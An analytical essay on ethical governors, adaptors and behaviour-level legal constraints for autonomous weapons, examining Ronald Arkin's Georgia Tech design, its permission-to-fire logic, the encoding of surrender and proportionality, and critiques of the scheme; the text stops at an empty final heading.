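# Ethical behaviour controls and ethical adaptors in autonomous weapons

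## The problem and the Georgia Tech design

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has switched it on. Ethical behaviour controls are software meant to keep such a weapon within the law. They limit the actions that the machine's control program can propose, or they check each proposed use of force before the weapon fires. An ethical adaptor tightens the limits on force after an attack has done more harm than the machine predicted, and it can end the use of force for the rest of the mission. The most fully specified design with both came from the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) between 2006 and 2012. In that work, "ethical" means only that the weapon complies with the law of war, the international rules on how armed force may be used, and with the orders in force for the mission.

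### Autonomous weapons and the rules of war

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks* (Bain, 2026), a paper from a US Army staff college symposium, defines such weapons as platforms "capable of selecting and engaging targets without human intervention" and notes that the US Defense Department also wants operators to be able to override the system. The legal difficulty comes from selecting targets, which a landmine does not do, although some people count it as an early autonomous weapon because it explodes without anyone deciding that it should.

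Weapons now in use do some of the target selection. McAuliffe (2026), a specialist in weapons technology, reports in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that Russia and Ukraine both use drones whose software recognises targets, navigates and steers to the point of impact. McAuliffe still calls these drones semi-autonomous, which in US usage means that they attack only targets an operator has picked. The difference between these drones and fully autonomous ones is shrinking, though. A Ukrainian report from October 2026 by Martyshchenko, with a headline that translates as "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator", quotes a remark that the software can see a target from a kilometre away when the operator may not see it at all. An operator in that position is approving a target the software has found. McAuliffe thinks battles with hundreds or thousands of fully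 autonomous drones are plausible within a few years, and worries that the pressure to field them will push aside human judgement about civilians and proportionate force.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In November 2026 a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main UN forum for the subject, failed to open negotiations on one. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The compromise text leaves open whether any future measures will bind states (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). So the general law of war applies, and a designer who wants to build it into a machine has to start from a few of its rules.

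Discrimination, which lawyers also call distinction, is the duty to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and protected objects such as hospitals, and to attack only the first group. For a machine, this is a classification problem on which people's lives depend.

Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule therefore tolerates some civilian deaths that the attacker foresees but does not intend, which philosophers justify by the doctrine of double effect. The Georgia Tech group preferred a stricter version from the political theorist Michael Walzer, the principle of double intention, which also requires the attacker to work to reduce those deaths. Under either principle, the machine must estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage and have some way to compare them.

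Military necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. The law also protects fighters who are *hors de combat*, meaning they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A person's status can change in seconds, so a target that was lawful when the machine chose it may be unlawful by the time the weapon is ready to fire.

Besides the law, military forces must follow rules of engagement, which are orders from a military authority that define when and how they may use force in a given operation. These rules can be stricter than the law. For example, a commander may forbid firing outside a marked zone, even at a lawful target.

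### The Army project

Arkin proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM. He called the proposal "a hard sell". The grant was far smaller than any he had previously received from the Defense Department, and he suggested this might reflect the department's level of interest in the subject. The plan was to survey opinion in the first year, work on the design in the second, and build and test a prototype in the third.

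The survey asked military personnel, policymakers, robotics researchers and members of the public what they thought of robots that kill. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the project's final report to the Army, gives the results. Respondents found these robots less acceptable the further control moved from a human, and 56% objected to an autonomous robot taking human life. Two thirds wanted robots held to a higher ethical standard than soldiers. About 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical, and 69% expected robots to make wars easier to start. Just under half thought guilt would be useful in a military robot, which is relevant to the ethical adaptor the group later built around a model of guilt.

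These numbers are a fair record of what technically minded people thought in 2007, but not much of a guide to what the public would accept. The survey was online, and the typical respondent was an American or western European man in his twenties or thirties with a degree, a lot of computer experience and a liking for technology. Only 11% of respondents were women. The group analysed the roboticists' answers statistically but compared the other samples only qualitatively.

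The design was the project's larger output. By the final report in September 2009, the group had produced the mathematical framework, several conference papers and technical reports, a book, and working prototypes inside MissionLab, its own program for specifying and simulating robot missions. Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, the project's web page, describes the aim as "an artificial conscience" and says that MissionLab can control physical robots as well as simulated ones. The lethal-force tests, however, were run only in simulation. The tests of the governor put an imaginary fixed-wing drone through a series of scenarios.

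### Four components between sensor and weapon

The design assumes a hybrid deliberative/reactive robot, which has two layers of control. The lower layer consists of behaviours, small routines that turn current sensor readings into responses such as "steer away from the obstacle" or "keep to the route". They are fast because they do little or no planning. The slower deliberative layer above them uses a map and a mission to work out a sequence of steps, and selects which behaviours should run. The robot needs both layers because planning alone would be too slow for a moving battlefield and behaviours alone could not carry out a mission. For example, the deliberative layer might plan a drone's patrol of a valley, while the behaviours keep the drone off the hillsides on the way.

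In such a robot, sensor data goes to a perception stage, which labels each possible target (as a combatant or noncombatant, for example) and attaches a certainty value, a number for the robot's confidence in the label. The behavioural controller uses this information to propose actions, which may include firing. The proposal then goes to the actuators, the hardware that moves the vehicle and releases the weapon. Arkin's group added ethical components at several points along this path and around it.

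The first is ethical behavioural control, which belongs inside the behavioural controller. The designer builds each behaviour so that it can propose only lawful uses of force, and an unlawful shot should never be an option.

The ethical governor sits between the controller and the actuators. It passes, changes or blocks each proposed lethal action, and notifies the planner and the human operator when it blocks one. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as "a bolt-on component" and take the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. A practical advantage of this design is that an engineer could in principle attach the governor to a robot whose controller somebody else had written.

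After the weapon has fired, the ethical adaptor compares the harm done with the harm predicted. If the harm is greater than predicted, the adaptor restricts which weapons the robot may use for the rest of the mission, and it can withdraw all of them.

The responsibility advisor is the interface to the people in charge. An operator uses it to accept the mission's rules before launch, and it handles any override during the mission.

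The final report lists working prototypes of the governor, the adaptor and the responsibility advisor, but none of ethical behavioural control, the component meant to stop unlawful proposals at their source. That component remained a set of design recommendations, and Arkin later listed confining behaviours within firm ethical limits among the problems still unsolved.

### The claim that a machine could do better than soldiers

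Arkin's case for building these systems, rather than keeping lethal decisions away from machines, is that machines might comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. He has put the claim at different strengths. In 2008 he told the *New York Times* that it was a "research hypothesis", a remark that the publisher of his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* prints alongside praise for it. The report to the Army says that robots can "perhaps" act more humanely than humans under great stress. He makes the claim most fully, and more boldly, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, where he writes that he is "convinced" machines can behave more ethically than soldiers, though never perfectly. A few pages later he says it is too early to tell whether the venture will succeed. The claim is best read as a hypothesis that Arkin strongly expects to be true.

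Arkin gives six reasons. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is doubtful, and a commander can sacrifice it. It can carry sensors that people lack, such as through-wall radar. Its designers can leave out anger, fear and frustration. It need not fall into "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin's example is the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can also combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could record and report violations by anyone on the battlefield, which might discourage them.

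These reasons vary widely in strength. Arkin's claims about sensors and the fast combining of information were forecasts when he made them. Machines do lack fear and anger, but this is a smaller advantage than it seems, because a person flying a drone by remote control is out of danger too. Arkin himself cites press reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. If crews far from the fighting still make such mistakes, removing the danger solves only part of the problem. The sixth reason does not require an armed robot, since an unarmed machine with a camera could do the reporting.

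For the human side of the comparison Arkin relied above all on a survey of American troops in Iraq, which the US Army Surgeon General's office completed in November 2006. It was the fourth in a series on mental health in the war and the first to ask about battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. The sample included 1,320 soldiers, as well as Marines. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, when it was not necessary. More than a third said that torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life or to get important information, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. On several questions Arkin gives the two services separately:

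| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a unit member for needless damage to private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

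Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants, and those who had lost a team member also committed more violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* similarly reported that soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely as others to hit or kick a noncombatant. This is the survey's best support for Arkin's argument, because it ties misconduct to something a machine does not have.

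The survey is a weak baseline for lethal force, though. Most of its figures record attitudes. The 10% figure records conduct, but it is self-reported and combines damaging property with beating civilians. None of the figures measures how often soldiers unlawfully shoot people, which is what a governor on a weapon is supposed to reduce. Arkin also cites an older study of Vietnam veterans in which every man who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. That study is much more relevant, but it doesn't separate the men who witnessed atrocities from those who took part in killing.

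Arkin's own list of why troops commit war crimes raises a further difficulty. A machine would be free of the revenge, frustration, immaturity and pleasure in killing that he lists. But he also lists unclear orders and pressure from above for a high body count, which come from the same chain of command that would write the robot's rules of engagement. A commander who wants a high body count can set loose rules for a machine as easily as for a platoon, perhaps more easily, since there are no soldiers to object. Lecture slides from ASU College of Law (2013) raise a similar worry about other countries, that many governments and armed groups might leave out constraints that the United States would program in.

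### The imagined machine

The obvious objection is that this argument compares the failures of real soldiers in an actual war with the virtues that designers hope to give a robot, which has no record. Any real weapon would have failings, some of them unlike anything in a survey of troops, such as a sensor error caused by dust, a situation for which nobody thought to write a rule, or the same software fault in every copy at once. The ASU slides set Arkin's claim beside the Surgeon General's survey and call for "a neutral party" to monitor what such machines are likely to be capable of. They also raise the question of how a system would recognise that it is in an ethically significant situation. Between a quarter and a third of the troops in the survey had faced situations that they recognised as ethical but did not know how to handle.

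Arkin concedes a good deal of this. He and his colleagues state that their design assumes accurate discrimination between targets, with a reliable measure of uncertainty, and that this was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations" when they wrote. He lists the work that remained, which is most of the job: turning treaties into rules that a machine can apply in real time, keeping behaviours within limits, telling combatants from noncombatants, adapting after a violation, and making responsibility clear. He argues that these are engineering problems, that sensors and computers will keep improving, and that an imperfect machine would still do some good if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same place.

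That last step is sound, provided that the machine really does kill fewer. The disagreement is therefore about whether it does, which would have to be measured. Roughly, the test would put soldiers and the machine in the same situations with the same rules of engagement, or what Arkin calls "comparable circumstances". The testers would count unlawful shots, civilian harm and the lawful targets that each side let go, because a robot that never fired would break no rules but would have no military use. The scenarios would need to include people who surrender, people who pretend to surrender, and opponents who have studied the machine and try to trick it. Someone other than the designers should choose the scenarios. The human side should include remote crews, and soldiers who have the same sensors and software as an aid, since several of Arkin's reasons for favouring an autonomous robot would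 apply equally to them.

Such a test would also need far more than a handful of simulated missions. Suppose that soldiers fire unlawfully in one engagement in a thousand (the figure is invented). The machine would have to complete about 3,000 engagements without firing unlawfully before anyone could say with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

The Georgia Tech simulations tested whether the software could work as designed, which was a reasonable first step. The project's final report lists no comparison with human soldiers, and no one has published one since. The claim that autonomous weapons could behave more ethically than soldiers is therefore about as well supported today as it was in 2008, even though machine perception has improved enormously.

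No military has publicly reported adopting the design. Asked whether the Defense Department would use it, Arkin told Communications of the ACM that "you never really know", and that a researcher gets "little or no feedback" after handing in a project. He was somewhat encouraged that the department kept talking to him. The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, as Bain summarises it, requires that commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that any AI in a weapon be consistent with five general principles: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Bain's survey of the department's guidance mentions no requirement for a governor or an adaptor on board the weapon.

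## Turning the law of war into constraints a machine can check

Software can enforce a rule only if someone has written it so that it evaluates to true or false for a given description of the scene. Arkin set out a scheme for such rules in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, and covered it again in his 2009 book. The security expert Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, reprinted part of the report's conclusion, where Arkin calls these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". The 2009 prototype of the governor kept the basic scheme but changed some details.

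### What the constraints carve out

The scheme starts from responses. A response is everything the robot does in a given situation, so a drone's response might combine a turn, a change of speed and the release of a missile. Arkin defines four sets of responses (with longer symbols than these):

- P contains every response the robot can make, across all the situations it can tell apart.
- L contains the lethal responses in P.
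- E contains the responses in L that satisfy C, the set of constraints drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin calls these the ethical lethal responses.
- The permissible responses are P − (L − E), which means everything in P except the lethal responses that break C.

Suppose a drone finds an enemy convoy near a hospital. It can fly on, take photographs, fire from the north or fire from the south. The blast would stay on the road if the drone fired from the north, but would reach the hospital if it fired from the south. C obliges the drone to attack convoys in this area and forbids shots that would damage a hospital. All four responses are in P and both shots are in L, but only the shot from the north is in E. The drone may therefore fly on, take photographs or fire from the north.

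Since C restricts only lethal force, every non-lethal response counts as permissible. The scheme therefore would not stop a robot from destroying an empty house, which can also be a war crime.

Arkin sets five requirements for the robot's controller:

1. Lethal force may result only in situations that C covers. In any other situation the robot must not use it.
2. The robot may carry out only permissible responses.
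3. If the controller produces an unlawful lethal response, the system must cancel it or turn it into an acceptable one, for instance by removing the lethal part. Alternatively, the design must prevent the controller from ever producing it.
4. At least one constraint from the rules of engagement must oblige the robot to use lethal force in the situation.
5. The constraints must make the robot comply with discrimination and proportionality, including Walzer's principle of double intention.

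The third requirement allows both the governor and ethical behavioural control. The first requirement is a version of the closed-world assumption from computer science. A database that makes this assumption treats anything it has no record of as false. Similarly, Arkin's robot must not kill in any situation its rules don't cover.

### Permission to fire

Arkin combines the constraints into a single yes-or-no value, permission to fire, or PTF. Write F for the prohibitions in C, O for the obligations, S for the current situation, and c(S) for the value of constraint c in that situation. Then:

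PTF(S) ⇔ [∀c ∈ F: c(S)] ∧ [∃c ∈ O: c(S)]

The robot has permission to fire if and only if it violates no prohibition and at least one obligation to fire applies.

The second half, the obligation, is there because legal permission alone is a poor reason to kill someone. The law of war mostly lists what a force may not attack and leaves the rest to commanders. An enemy soldier asleep in a barracks is usually a lawful target, so with prohibitions alone, a drone on its way to bomb a bridge would have permission to kill every such soldier it passed. The obligation requires each shot to serve the mission. In a 2017 paper for the United Nations, Arkin compares this to the position of a soldier, whose lethal acts must also serve an assigned mission. "Obligation" is a strong word, however, because even when PTF is true, the governor must still find a weapon and a firing position with acceptable expected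 harm to civilians, and it holds fire if there are none.

If someone forgets to load the obligations, the robot never fires, because the formula requires at least one obligation to be true. But a robot that is missing a prohibition checks only the prohibitions it has, so it can fire when the missing one would have forbidden it.

This weakens the first requirement. Suppose a robot is obliged to attack enemy trucks inside a marked zone, and one truck has captured villagers in the back. If nobody wrote a rule about prisoners in vehicles and the robot's perception has no label for them, the obligation applies, the robot breaches none of its prohibitions, and the formula permits it to fire. The first requirement does not prevent this, even though nobody anticipated the case, because Arkin defines coverage over the situations a robot can discern, and to this robot the truck looks like any other.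 The closed-world rule guards only against situations that the robot can recognise as unfamiliar, which are probably the less dangerous kind.

There is also a trap in the signs. In the 2007 formula, a prohibition is true when the robot is complying with it. The 2009 prototype stores the condition that breaches the prohibition, so the software counts the prohibitions as "satisfied" only when all of them are false. In the same notation, the prototype evaluates:

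PTF(S) ⇔ [∀c ∈ F: ¬c(S)] ∧ [∃c ∈ O: c(S)]

Both versions give the same answer if programmers write the rules for the version they are using. Putting the prototype's rules into the 2007 formula would produce a robot that could fire only when it was violating every prohibition at once.

### A constraint, field by field

Each constraint in the prototype is a small record. The group's published example protects cultural property:

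| Field | Purpose | Cultural-property example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Source of the rule | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A label for the operator | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | The legal rule in ordinary language | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
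| Classification | A category, such as discrimination or proportionality, that sets the order of checking | Absent from the published example |
| Logical form | The condition that the software evaluates | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The software decides from the logical form, which in this example does not match the description written above it for human readers. The description forbids attacks on cultural property, while the condition forbids attacks on any identified target near a cultural landmark. The condition is stricter than the law in one respect, since it would protect a tank parked beside a museum even from a weapon too small to damage the building. It also leaves out the law's exceptions, under which a monument can lose its protection if the enemy uses it as a firing position. Both differences make the system more likely to hold fire, which is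 the right way for a prototype to err. Still, the machine would be enforcing a rule that an engineer wrote, and somebody would have to decide how many metres count as "proximity".

The record is also unsafe by itself. If the robot has not identified its target, TargetDiscriminated is false, which makes the whole condition false, so the software finds no breach even if a cathedral is next to the target. The prototype avoids this by checking whether the target has been identified before it evaluates any prohibition.

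The prototype keeps its records in two databases. Long-term memory holds the law of war and the standing rules of engagement, which apply to every mission, and all of its constraints are prohibitions. Short-term memory holds the rules for the current mission, which can be prohibitions or obligations. The law therefore gives the robot only reasons not to fire, and every reason to fire comes from an order. Planners can replace the mission rules for each operation, but changing the rules in long-term memory requires two-key permission.

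The prototype's conditions use propositional logic, which treats each statement as a single unit, true or false, and combines statements only with words like AND, OR and NOT. Arkin told Robohub that much of his group's work was based on first-order predicate logic, which can also refer to individual things and make statements about some or all of them. In his view, the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". The museum rule is one of these explicit cases, provided someone has chosen a distance.

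### Encoding surrender

Surrender is harder. The treaty rule is in Article 41 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It protects a person who is in the enemy's power, who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend themselves. In each case the protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. In predicate logic, for a person x:

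HorsDeCombat(x) ⇔ [InEnemyPower(x) ∨ SignalsSurrender(x) ∨ Incapacitated(x)] ∧ ¬HostileAct(x) ∧ ¬Escaping(x)

A prohibition in the prototype's style would then store "x is the target AND HorsDeCombat(x)" as the breach. Both conditions must refer to the same person, because one soldier in a trench may raise his hands while the man beside him keeps shooting.

The structure of the rule carries over well, but most of the difficulty is in evaluating its predicates. A designer can list signs of surrender, such as raised hands, a white flag or a dropped rifle, but the law also protects people who make the intention clear in ways not on the list. A "hostile act" is no easier to identify. A wounded man who reaches into his jacket may be reaching for a grenade or a bandage. A man crawling away from a burning vehicle may be escaping capture or the fire, and the formula gives opposite results in the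 two cases.

The article also protects a person who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. This sets a standard for the observer, so facts about the person alone can't settle whether it applies. If a drone's camera is too coarse to show a raised hand, it isn't clear whether the test is what should have been recognised from the drone's images or what a nearby soldier would have seen. If the designer bases the test on the drone's images, a lower-resolution camera weakens the protection.

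An attacker who doubts whether a person is a legitimate target must presume that the person is protected, as the campaign group Article 36 notes in *Targeting people* (2019). The formula above can have the opposite effect. If the robot has no evidence about SignalsSurrender and treats the missing fact as false, it finds no breach and treats the person as a legitimate target. The designer could instead forbid fire unless the robot has positive evidence that x is still fighting. This would protect more people than the law does, because the law permits attacks on enemy soldiers who are doing nothing hostile at the time. It fits Arkin's argument that a robot can risk holding fire when a soldier could not, but a commander would have to give up many lawful targets.

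There may also be no agreed law to encode. The treaty's wording on proportionality mentions only harm to civilians, and lawyers disagree about whether harm to a surrendering soldier counts when a commander weighs an attack on someone near him. Article 36 describes the basic rules as generally accepted but their application as widely disputed. A human force can leave such a question unsettled for decades, but code will contain an answer even if the programmer never deliberately chose one.

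### Standards that need judgement

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Much of the law of war consists of standards. Proportionality depends on whether the expected civilian harm is "excessive", and an attacker must do everything "feasible" to verify the target. The law doesn't list the cases each word covers, and critics of Arkin's scheme argue that nobody could write such a list.

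A designer can replace a standard with a number, for example by allowing at most two expected civilian deaths for a target of middling importance. The prototype does something similar with its military necessity level. Someone still makes the judgement, but earlier and for a class of targets rather than a particular one. A legal team with a week to think may judge better than a tired officer with a minute. But the legal test depends on the military advantage expected from the particular attack. A bridge may be worth a great deal until the army has crossed it and nothing afterwards, and a table drawn up before the crossing will not reflect the change unless someone updates it.

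*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) gives the most careful account of what following such a law involves. Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, finds three difficulties. First, the rules are of different types and form only a loose hierarchy, so an agent has to know which one gives way when they conflict. Second, the meaning of their terms changes with context. Third, an agent must reconcile each rule with countless other rules and cases, so it cannot know in advance which facts will matter. Arkin's formula handles the first difficulty bluntly, by blocking any shot that would breach a prohibition. It leaves the meaning of terms to whoever defines the predicates, and it does not reason across cases. Schieman allows that the problems may be solvable, since humans solve them.

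Schieman also distinguishes following a rule from acting in accordance with it. Someone who types with shoes on complies with a possible rule that typists must wear shoes, but isn't following it. Schieman uses the philosopher Paul Boghossian's account, on which an agent follows a rule only if it accepts the rule and acts as it does because of that acceptance. The distinction matters for prediction, because compliance by luck gives no reason to expect compliance next time. Explicit constraints do better here than a weapon that has only learned from examples, because when the governor blocks a shot, a particular rule caused the block and an investigator can read that rule.

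The claim that nobody can list the cases in advance applies mainly to conditions written by hand. Language models now apply loosely worded standards to cases nobody listed. A designer could use one to judge whether a person is surrendering and pass the answer to a constraint as a true or false value. This would remove the need for a list, but also much of what made constraints attractive, because engineers can't read a neural network the way they can read a logical condition.

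### Whose rules, and for what purpose

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, attacks the scheme more broadly. He argues that Arkin confuses laws, the rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules, which have different properties. The constraint set C does mix them. It includes both treaty law and a commander's orders for a single afternoon, and Arkin calls whatever passes both "ethical". This is consistent with Arkin's narrow definition of the word, but telling a politician that a weapon has an ethical governor is still misleading.

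Matthias also objects to the comparison with Watt's steam governor because the robot's designer and operator have a conflict of interest that the steam engine's owner did not. The owner wanted the engine to run at a safe speed, whereas a force at war wants to win and the constraints hinder it. Yet the same force writes the constraints, loads them and decides which are active. Matthias concludes that effective control is impossible under Arkin's proposal. This is too strong, because armies do restrain themselves, sometimes to their considerable disadvantage, and a written constraint is harder to ignore under pressure than a training manual. He is right, though, that the mathematics does not protect C from the people who write it.

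He also argues that the scheme neglects conscience and dissent, because a soldier can refuse an order that breaks no written rule, whereas the governor can block only what somebody has already prohibited. Finally, he warns that such software would regulate the battlefield ad hoc, beyond public scrutiny and democratic control. For example, choosing the distance that counts as "proximity" in the museum rule amounts to interpreting a treaty, and the choice could be kept in a classified file that no court or parliament ever sees. Governments could address much of this problem by publishing their constraint sets, but an enemy would then know where its tanks would be safe from attack.

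The philosopher MacIntosh (2017) takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that much of what matters in legal and moral life is trying to discipline ourselves to follow rules, and that such rules could "easily" be the basis for automated systems in law, policing and morality. He thinks handing enforcement to robots would serve the ideals of law. His argument is strongest where the law consists of firm rules that people break out of anger or self-interest. It is little help with the word "excessive", which even a perfectly disciplined officer would have to interpret.

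Arkin himself replies more modestly that the machine needs only what he calls bounded morality, which means keeping to moral standards in the situations it was designed for, on a specific kind of mission. In a 2013 article, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he suggests using such machines to clear rooms, counter snipers and guard the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. Designers need to encode only the parts of the law of war that the mission will raise, and the first requirement is supposed to keep the robot from killing anywhere else.

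Limiting a weapon to narrow missions is the best answer available to the charge that the law is too open-ended to write down, and for some missions it is probably enough. A weapon that attacks only incoming missiles over open sea will seldom have to consider surrender. Arkin's examples are less reassuring, because rooms can contain families, and North Korean soldiers have walked across the demilitarised zone to defect, so even a sentry robot there would need a working definition of surrender. A narrow mission reduces the number of hard cases, but the robot still has to recognise the ones that occur.

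Arkin returned to the problem in 2025 in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written with Alan Wagner of Penn State and two colleagues from Lockheed Martin and funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They still hold that deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, can formalise the law of war, but they now use the encoded law to score weapons before deployment. Their "ethics knowledge graph" starts with the claim that the weapon acts ethically and splits it into smaller claims until it reaches ones that evidence from simulations can support. A weapon scores 0 if the proposed use is illegal and 1 if it meets the legal minimum, with higher numbers for percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters record merits beyond what the law requires, such as A for double intention.

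Separating the letters from the numbers partly answers Matthias's complaint about mixing law with morality. The group gives the example of child soldiers, whom it may be lawful to shoot in self-defence even though a decent soldier would look for another way. The score of 1 depends on a military lawyer's definition of minimal compliance, a sensible arrangement that leaves the hardest part of the encoding to a person.

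The paper also shows how easily a rule's meaning can change when it is translated for a machine. It defines proportionality as avoiding excessive force for the military objective, without mentioning civilians. A weapon programmed with that definition would use small bombs but would not count the people near them. The group describes its graph as still under development and refers readers to Arkin's 2009 book for more detail on the relevant law. Arkin's publication list at Georgia Tech, *Ronald Craig Arkin*, includes an April 2026 follow-up on measuring how ethically difficult a situation is for such a weapon.

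## Ethical behavioural control: limits built into each behaviour

Ethical behavioural control applies legal constraints inside the robot's behaviours, the earliest point where a designer could apply them. Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of course slides on Arkin's book, explained this with the steam engine that gave the governor its name: "Don't shovel too much coal to begin with!"

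### From stimulus to response

A behaviour is a function that takes a stimulus s and returns a response r. Briggs gives the example of a robot that stops if it detects an obstacle and drives ahead if the path is clear. In Arkin's design each stimulus has two parts, a class p (such as "combatant") and the certainty value λ. The behaviour compares λ with a certainty threshold τ, which planners set before the mission:

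β(p, λ) = ∅ if λ < τ, and f(p, λ) otherwise

Here ∅ means no response, and f is the response the designer has written. A high threshold makes a behaviour that fires a weapon more cautious, because the weapon does not fire when there is no response. The same threshold would be dangerous in obstacle avoidance, because the drone would ignore a hillside it had detected with only moderate confidence. Arkin's design avoids this problem by allowing a separate threshold for each class.

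Several behaviours usually run at once, and the robot has to combine their responses into one command, ρ:

ρ = coord(G ∗ B(S))

S is the list of current stimuli, B(S) is the list of responses to them, and G is the list of gains, the weights that multiply the responses. The coordination function, coord, produces the final command, either by adding the weighted responses or by selecting one behaviour and discarding the others. Suppose a drone's route behaviour calls for a turn of 4 degrees left with a gain of 1, and its avoidance behaviour calls for 6 degrees right with a gain of 1.5. Adding the weighted responses gives 9 − 4 = 5 degrees right. A function that uses the gains only to rank the behaviours, and selects the highest-ranked one, would turn the drone 6 degrees right.

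Ethical behavioural control puts a condition on every behaviour i:

∀i ∀s: βᵢ(s) ∉ Uᵢ

Uᵢ is the set of unlawful lethal responses that behaviour i could produce. No behaviour may output an unlawful use of lethal force, whatever the robot senses. Arkin uses response sets to apply this test to the whole robot, and here the same test applies to each behaviour. Obstacle avoidance passes automatically because none of its responses is lethal, so the designer can concentrate on the few behaviours that release weapons.

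A behaviour with built-in limits can search for a lawful shot, for example by flying round to the other side of a convoy, while one that relies on a check at the end may propose the same unlawful shot again and again. Built-in limits also give some protection if the later check fails. However, they make more work for the engineers, because a change in the rules of engagement may affect several behaviours, and anyone who adds a new behaviour must show that it is lawful for every possible stimulus.

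The condition also makes behaviours more complicated than they look. Whether a shot at a tank is lawful may depend on whether there is a hospital behind it, so a behaviour that receives only "tank, 95% certain" can satisfy the condition only by never firing. Its input has to include everything nearby that the law protects. Behaviours are fast because they are small and respond to few inputs, and legal limits make them less simple.

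### Engaging a target, step by step

Arkin's example is a behaviour for engaging an enemy target. It has three steps, and a different part of the law matters most in each:

1. **Identify the target.** The robot must establish that the target is a combatant or a military object, as discrimination requires.
2. **Choose a weapon and a firing pattern.** Proportionality and double intention apply here. The robot needs a combination that will work against the target and keep civilian harm low.
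3. **Assess the damage, then re-engage or stop.** The robot makes a battle damage assessment, an estimate of what the strike destroyed and whom it hurt. If the target is still a threat, the robot goes back to the earlier steps. If the target is out of action, necessity no longer justifies a shot, and any wounded survivors may be *hors de combat*.

The third step should prevent the common error in simple control programs of repeating an action until a counter runs out. For example, a drone ordered to fire two missiles at a truck could kill the crew with the second as they crawled away from the first strike. Arkin's scheme requires a separate justification for the second missile.

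The certainty test in the first step has three outcomes. If λ reaches τ and the other constraints allow it, the robot may fire. If the target could be hostile but λ is too low, the robot investigates. If the target turns out to be protected, or the robot cannot determine its status, it disengages. In Arkin and colleagues' description, a robot that is investigating uses tactics that raise certainty instead of "shooting first and asking questions later". A drone might descend, change its viewing angle or switch to an infrared camera.

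The threshold alone does not determine whether the drone should investigate or disengage, since λ is below τ in both cases. Without another rule, such as a time limit, the drone could circle a doubtful target until it ran out of fuel. Investigating can also change the evidence. People who see an armed drone coming down towards them may run or shoot at it, and frightened civilians who run can look like fighters taking cover. The test is also only as reliable as λ, which depends on the robot's perception.

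### Rules on paper and rules in training

Arkin borrowed a way of thinking about these limits from the US Army. In *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces: A Matter of Training, Not Lawyering*, Martins (1994) contrasted two ways of getting soldiers to follow the rules. One treats the rules as legislation, a text that headquarters issues and soldiers must interpret and apply to their situation. The other treats them as a skill, which soldiers learn by practising a few principles in realistic scenarios until they respond correctly under pressure. Martins favoured training because a frightened soldier at a checkpoint has no time to interpret written rules.

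His principles form the acronym RAMP:

- **Return fire** with aimed fire. Soldiers may always use necessary force against a hostile act.
- **Anticipate attack.** They may fire first, but only if they see clear signs of hostile intent.
- **Measure** the amount of force, if time and circumstances permit.
- **Protect** with deadly force only human life and property that the commander has designated.

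The governor resembles the first approach because it looks up written constraints for each proposed shot, while ethical behavioural control resembles the second because the rules are part of how the robot acts. The comparison is useful for design because it suggests building a few simple limits into each behaviour and rehearsing them against many scenarios, including misleading ones.

It is less convincing as evidence that the approach would work. A trained soldier brings ordinary human understanding to the principles and can recognise "hostile intent" in forms that no instructor mentioned. Arkin's behaviours were ordinary programs, so building the rules into them only moved the text to a different place. Two of the four principles also concern self-defence, but Arkin's first argument for robots was that they do not need to defend themselves. The permission to "anticipate attack" exists mainly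 because soldiers' lives are at stake, so it makes more sense for a robot that protects people than for one that protects only itself.

### Why lawful behaviours can produce an unlawful command

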